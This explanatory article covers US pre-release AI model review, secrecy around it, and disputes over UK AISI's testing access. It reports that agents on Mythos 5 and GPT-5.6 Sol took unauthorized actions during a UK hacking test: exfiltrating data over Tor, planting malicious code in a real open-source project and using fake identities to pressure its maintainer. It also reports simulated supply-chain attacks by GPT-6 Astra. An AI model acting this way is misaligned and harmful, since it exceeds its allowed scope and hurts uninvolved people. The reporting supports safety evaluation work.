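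Those people said the framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* reported that the framework does not clearly define either condition. Open models are exempt, and under its text the framework should not be read as restricting them after release. Officials told companies that they were considering extending it to open-weight models, according to Mitchell's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026).

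The framework exempts open models, which are the hardest releases to reverse. Including them would have had a limited effect on Chinese models, because their developers would be unlikely to give American intelligence agencies early access. But the framework could have covered open models from American companies.

During the review, models stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. The framework also restricts employees' access, but it is unclear whether that means government employees, the company's own staff or both. If the restriction covers the company's engineers, they might have to stop working on the safeguards during the review, which would make an early start much less useful. Officials from several offices take part, and a company may have to wait for all of them to finish.

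Officials also encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to public release. This makes the results more relevant to what customers will get, but companies then start the review late. In the worked schedule, a late start moves a company towards the bottom row of the table, where a full 30-day review adds almost a month.

### Has anyone used it?

The best evidence that the framework is in use comes from a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that asked for documents about the framework. The government withheld the documents but had to list them. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the list includes 28 records, dated June 25 to September 17, that identify trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before release. Almost all are emails to AI companies.

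These records show that officials were clearing individual customers for early access, but they don't show how many models were involved. Some predate the framework and probably concern GPT-5.6, whose limited preview began on June 26. The latest date from about two weeks after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on September 3.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, mentioned the US review at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, according to *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026). A 30-day review that began on August 4, when officials presented the framework to companies, would have ended on September 3. But it is not public when OpenAI gave the government access to the model, and the company had its own safety reasons for slowing the release.

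Google gave the government access to another model, 3.5 Flash Cyber, before releasing it in July. Google did this before the framework was complete, so the framework may have changed little for companies already cooperating. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework was expected to mirror evaluations already under way.

### CAISI's loss of independence

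The government has also made CAISI's work harder to follow. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government carried out the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarized a Wall Street Journal report. Some officials thought the order had assigned work to a new group that CAISI was already doing. A month earlier, the Commerce Department had removed a web page about CAISI's agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and given no explanation, Transformer reported.

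The halt was only partial, as NIST has since published assessments of Chinese models, including GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. CAISI tested Kimi K3 jointly with UK AISI. Chinese developers had already released these models, so the assessments don't show how the government handles an American model before launch. Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, complained that even the reports on Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship.

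CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, in April after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. *Khanna letter to Commerce on CAISI* (2026) asked the commerce secretary to explain the turnover and the blocked reports. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, was also running CAISI, which still had no permanent leader in early November.

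On September 29, Trump ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.

In October the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited an official who attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) cited two former officials who said in November that the White House had asked the center's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

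Critics of this arrangement fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings inconvenient for the industry. Its defenders think being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. Its annual funding is small, at $10 million according to ABC News or $15 million by Transformer's estimate. Closer ties to the White House might also make its findings more likely to affect a launch, because officials there decided to ask OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6. But if the findings stay private, outsiders won't be able to tell whether a delay had a technical reason.

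In a letter to Cairncross and Kratsios, Republican senator Ted Budd supported the NSA's role but asked them to let CAISI publish its research where possible, because researchers and businesses use it to judge which models are safe (Office of Senator Budd, *CAISI Letter*, 2026).

### The refused document request

Protect Democracy asked four government offices for the framework in August 2026 and sued them on September 1. In its *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), the group argued that the documents would soon lose their value because "new frontier models are moving through the secret review process now". The government soon produced 132 pages, but Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) found that they disclosed very little.

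The two sides then agreed to narrow the request to a few key documents, including the framework and the legal basis for it. On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found. They totaled 60 pages and included the framework, a seven-page document dated July 31. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the refusal as of early November.

The government gave several legal grounds against disclosure, including national security, confidential business information and the privacy of advice to the president. It argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". However, a White House official implied to Axios in August that the framework was unclassified, while saying the administration would not "broadcast" such documents to everyone just because they were unclassified. The national security exemption normally applies only to classified information,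 so either someone had classified the framework or the official was speaking imprecisely.

### The arguments about secrecy

There are strong security reasons to keep some of these documents secret. If the government published its hacking tests, developers could train models to pass them, and foreign agencies could learn which attacks American officials fear most. If it published a list of trusted partners, thieves would know which organizations had access to an unreleased model. The names on that list also come from customer lists that companies gave the government in confidence.

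Those reasons apply much less to the review procedure. Without disclosing any test questions, officials could publish how long a review lasts, who makes the decision and how a company can object. According to Forlini, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the secrecy "baffling" and objected to having "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

Secrecy can also affect competition. Companies that were not briefed cannot easily tell whether their next model is covered or how much time to allow for a review. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that smaller laboratories were unhappy about this. The leading developers, which commented on the draft, can plan their launches around rules that a new competitor may never have seen. This matters less for companies whose models are well below the threshold, but they can only be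 sure they are below it if they know roughly where it is.

Protect Democracy is concerned about favouritism. Allen (2026) argued in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the administration had a record of rewarding and punishing companies and should not expect the public to trust it blindly. No public evidence shows that officials have used the framework to reward or punish companies, but outsiders would probably not find out if they had, because the criteria and decisions are secret.

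### Is the framework voluntary?

The framework is legally voluntary. The order contains no penalty for refusing, and it rules out the licensing system some officials had suggested when they spoke of an "FDA for AI", as Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* noted. Companies also have their own reasons to take part. OpenAI and Anthropic gave the institutes early access in 2024, long before any government had forced a model offline, and credited the testers with finding real flaws.

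The case against the word "voluntary" rests mainly on the export controls that the Commerce Department put on Fable 5 ten days after Trump signed the order. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the controls implicitly threatened every other developer. It quotes Altman's remark that GPT-5.6 was starting in a limited preview "instead of the open access launch we were planning on". That remark makes it more likely that OpenAI originally wanted a general release on June 26, though the company had told officials that week that it planned a staggered release.

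Lawyers foresaw some of this pressure in an article on Mondaq, a legal commentary website. They wrote that participation might become "closer to de facto mandatory" because a company that refused would risk damage to its reputation and closer national security scrutiny.

No leading developer is publicly known to have refused a review and released a covered model anyway. Such a case would be the best test of whether the framework is voluntary in practice as well as in law. If the government did nothing, the framework would look voluntary. If it responded with export controls, companies would have good reason to treat the review as compulsory.

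For now, the framework's effect on launch schedules probably depends on the company. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would find it hard to refuse testing because they have a lot to lose from a dispute with the government. A developer of open models does not have to take part under the current rules, and one with less advanced models may not be invited.

### Proposals in Congress

Congress could replace these informal expectations with rules, but it has not enacted any. The Congressional Research Service lists a 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, that would require evaluations of certain models before deployment. It also describes a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, that would cover transparency and security testing for frontier models. By August 2026, members had also introduced a Frontier Act and an AI Kill Switch Act, which the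 Center for American Progress considers early attempts to address the problem.

The Center for American Progress wants a law that gives the president a clear but temporary power to restrict a dangerous model. The government would have to disclose its use of the power, companies could challenge it in court, and Congress might be able to overrule it. Such a law could cause more delays than the present system, because officials would no longer have to rely on requests or stretch export controls to cover a chatbot. But a company would know who could stop its launch and how to appeal.

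The details of such a law would matter more to launch schedules than whether it made testing mandatory. A compulsory review with a firm 30-day limit could delay a launch less than a voluntary one that lasts until several White House offices are satisfied. A company could also plan for a fixed limit months ahead.

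## What happens when an institute is left out or must wait its turn?

An institute that gets no access before release cannot influence the safeguards a model launches with. If it must wait for another government to finish testing, it loses testing time unless the company delays the launch. UK AISI faced both problems in September 2026. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute, and Politico then reported that the White House wanted American agencies to test new models first. By mid-October the White House had reportedly dropped that request.

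### Mythos 5.1

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on September 1. It uses the same underlying model as the generally available Fable 5.1 but lets vetted researchers do sensitive cybersecurity and biology work that Fable 5.1 blocks. By September 9 the Financial Times had reported that Anthropic had not submitted the model to UK AISI, although similar American organizations had received it. Kelly (2026) writes in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time the institute had not helped test an Anthropic model before release.

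Anthropic did not mention the institute in its launch announcement. The company wrote that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations" and that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, including international ones. This suggests American officials had some say in who received the model.

According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, the Cabinet Office said only that UK AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic". The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, later acknowledged publicly that it lacked access, so that part of the story no longer depends on unnamed sources, though the claim that the decision caused concern among British officials still does.

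The limit to American organizations does not fully explain the decision. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, pointed out that Mythos 5 had also gone only to selected American organizations after a US government review, yet UK AISI had still tested it. The institute was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, another model with very strong hacking abilities, in the week that Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, so any general ban on British testing at that point had at least one exception.

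### The request to let American agencies go first

On September 24, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. An unnamed senior official told Politico that the White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. The official explained the request by saying "they're American companies" and called it "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out".

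*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. The White House did not respond to either outlet. The request's existence is fairly well established because officials from two governments described it, though both did so anonymously. Its date and exact terms are not public.

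The official's claim about existing policy does not fit the earlier record very well. UK AISI tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds before its general release on July 9, while CAISI was still working on the model during the limited preview. UK AISI could hardly have fitted all those rounds into the two days between the reported American "green light" and the release. American officials may have started first, but they apparently did not make UK AISI wait for them to finish.

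It is also unclear which models the request affected. On September 22, two days before Politico's story, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) connected these models to the request and described Opus 5.5 as the second model Anthropic had withheld in a month. Neither company had confirmed this when the article came out.

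Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that the White House's instruction had prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. But Butcher dated the instruction to September, and the model launched on September 1. Officials could have made the request some time before journalists learned of it. According to Stan, Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far.

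American pressure still seems the most likely explanation. The Commerce Department had forced two Anthropic models offline in June. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) describes how, by July, the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. After that, Anthropic had good reason to take even an informal request seriously.

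### The July incident and the paused evaluations

Relations between Anthropic and UK AISI had also been difficult that summer. In late July the institute ran a hacking test in which AI agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated company network. Staff ran the test 122 times across seven models. They left internet access on so that the agents could download tools, and switched off the developers' classifiers.

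On July 28 UK AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. An agent running on Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It had also created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who rejected the code. The institute stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorized actions in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) adds that Mythos 5's actions came from nine of its 43 runs. UK AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

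UK AISI accepted part of the blame. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the intended scope. Nobody had told the agents to leave outside people alone, and no system monitored the test as it ran. But in other runs the agent behaved the same way even though it had the instructions it needed to solve the task legitimately. The institute now requires staff to justify internet access for each test and is adding live monitoring.

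Anthropic's pause followed a different set of incidents. On July 30, the company disclosed that Claude models had broken into real systems during three tests in an outside partner's environment, which a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. Anthropic then paused outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models for "several weeks" and briefly stopped its own. Reuters reported on August 31, the day before the Mythos 5.1 launch, that the outside evaluations had resumed.

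No published account attributes the Mythos 5.1 decision to the British incident or the pause. Ticong described the incident alongside the decision but did not say why the decision was made.

The dates allow for a practical connection. The pause covered several of the weeks in which UK AISI would normally have been measuring the new model's hacking abilities. Anthropic also set new rules requiring outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the test environment was isolated, and to keep hacking tests offline by default, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems*. UK AISI's July set-up would not have met those rules, and the institute may not have finished changing it by late August.

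This explanation has weaknesses too. A pause in hacking tests would not have stopped UK AISI from testing the model's biology knowledge, and it would not explain why American organizations received the model. A falling-out over the incident is also unlikely. In August Anthropic said it looked forward to working with the institute on the investigation, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). The two published their analyses together on October 23.

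Anthropic suspended one kind of test for several weeks in August, which may have affected outside testing of Mythos 5.1. The company is not known to have delayed the September 1 launch to make up for the pause. Testers who had not finished before the pause had only the days between the restart and the launch, and the exact restart date is not public.

### Tests side by side and tests in turn

Suppose a company has a model ready for testing 14 days before launch, and an American and a British institute each need 10 days with it. If they start together, both finish on day 10 and the company has four days for repairs. If the British institute has to wait for the American one to finish, the two tests take 20 days, which is six more than the company has.

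| Invented case | American test | British test | Launch | Days for repairs after the last test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | Days 0 to 10 | Days 0 to 10 | Day 14 | 4 |
| In turn, launch date kept | Days 0 to 10 | Days 10 to 14 | Day 14 | 0 |
| In turn, with a three-day handover, launch date kept | Days 0 to 10 | Days 13 to 14 | Day 14 | 0 |
| In turn, both tests complete | Days 0 to 10 | Days 10 to 20 | Day 20 | 0 |
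| In turn, both tests complete, with time for repairs | Days 0 to 10 | Days 10 to 20 | Day 24 | 4 |

If the company keeps its launch date, UK AISI loses six of its ten days. If the company waits for both tests, it launches six days late, or ten days late if it also keeps the four days for repairs. The handover row allows for the time American officials might need to write up their results and agree that UK AISI can begin. A three-day handover would leave UK AISI with one day of testing if the launch date stayed the same.

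Four days would still be enough for automated tests and a first attack on the safeguards, but would leave little time for elicitation or reading transcripts.

The company could avoid the delay by starting the American test earlier. If that test began ten days before the 14-day period, the American institute would finish on day 0 and the British test could run to day 10, leaving four days for repairs. But the American testers would have an older version of the model, and officials running the August framework prefer near-final ones.

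Testing in turn lets the second institute build on the first one's findings and check whether the company's repairs worked. Institutes that test side by side may spend time finding the same flaw, and the company has to support both teams at once. The institutes reduced this overlap in 2024 by running different tests and comparing notes as they went. A British team that tested second would get the benefits of going second only if the Americans shared their results and the company made repairs between the tests. Reports of the White House request mention no promise to share results.

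The obvious way for a company to satisfy the White House and keep its launch date is to shorten the British test. No published agreement guarantees UK AISI a set number of days for testing, so it could do little except complain. An open-ended American review would make things worse, because UK AISI would not know when to have its staff and computers ready.

### What is lost when UK AISI is absent

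UK AISI's testing of GPT-6 Astra shows what the institute might have contributed on Mythos 5.1. After the July incident, the institute wanted to know whether newer models would also attack outsiders during a hacking exercise. It tested Astra before the public release using Petri, a tool in which language models simulate the whole scenario, so the agent's attacks cannot reach anything real. The institute published its results on September 28 in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026). Astra carried out supply-chain attacks, which plant malicious code in software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of the simulations (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*).

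The closest public figure for Mythos 5.1 comes from its developer, Anthropic, which recreated one of its own incidents as a simulation. Mythos 5.1 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5. This is a large improvement if it carries over to real situations, which Anthropic said was uncertain. The 30% figure cannot be compared with Astra's 29.2% because the two tests used different scenarios and definitions of harm.

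An outside check would have been especially useful here because Anthropic's earlier checks had missed this kind of problem. The company acknowledged that its tests before release "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". It has since added tests for the specific behaviours it found, but expects other gaps to remain. A second team with different methods has a better chance of finding them. UK AISI's July test found serious behaviour partly because its set-up was so permissive, although nobody should repeat that method on the open internet.

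The institute probably loses less in testing safeguards. Mythos 5.1 goes to vetted users and has deliberately weaker protections, so attacking those protections would reveal little about the risk from the general public. Fable 5.1's protections matter more for that risk, and the institute can attack them now that the model is on sale. But other attackers will already be able to exploit any flaw it finds, and without Anthropic's help the institute will not have the classifier scores and unprotected model versions that sped up its earlier work.

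An institute that misses one model may also test later ones less effectively. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that sustained collaboration lets outside teams develop "deep system expertise" and uncover more complex flaws than a single evaluation would. A team that misses a version has to catch up on whatever changed.

The public also loses information. Because the White House restricts what CAISI publishes, there may be no published government findings on an American model that the British institute doesn't test.

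### The American reasons for going first

The stated security reason is sensible, though limited. A model that finds software flaws faster than people can is useful to whoever gets it first. If American agencies get it first, they can look for and repair weaknesses in their own systems before other users find them.

That is a stronger argument for delaying a general release than for delaying a test by a close ally. A small team at UK AISI would study the model, and its access need not lead to wider distribution. Testing has its own risks, since UK AISI's agents had attacked real people in July and the staff had not noticed for up to three days. An American official could cite those risks as a reason for delay, though none is publicly known to have done so, and American testers could have made the same mistake.

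The official's other reason was that the developers are American. The Bletchley statement gives this some support, because it tied each government's role in testing to models developed in its own country. Britain could appeal to the statement's other principle, that governments must protect their citizens from models deployed on their territory. That claim was fairly weak for Mythos 5.1, which only American organizations could use at launch, but much stronger for models on sale to British customers. A request covering every new frontier model would delay British testing of those models too.

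The United States also loses a benefit when it makes UK AISI wait, because the much larger British institute helps American companies fix their products at no cost to American taxpayers.

### Britain's response and the autumn models

British ministers responded mainly in private. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its request after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister. According to Butcher, the change restored UK AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), a Reuters account in the Straits Times, noted that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet responded to requests for comment. One newspaper is therefore the only source for the reversal, and it is unclear whether American agencies still expect to start testing first.

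The restriction lasted about six weeks if it was already in force when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, or less than three weeks if it began shortly before Politico's story. Either way, it was long enough to cover the whole access window for a model launched midway through.

Britain also took a firmer line in public. The day after the Telegraph's report, Narayan was due to argue in a London speech that the leading AI companies could not be left to regulate themselves. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had already promised at the United Nations to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek common international safety standards. Neither step gives UK AISI a right to see an American model before launch.

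UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. The institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published on December 1, describes a test on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. The model's hacking safeguards were disabled for the test, which normally requires the developer's cooperation, so OpenAI was evidently still working with the institute. It is unclear whether the test took place before or after the launch, and whether UK AISI had access to Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2 or Gemini 4 before their release.
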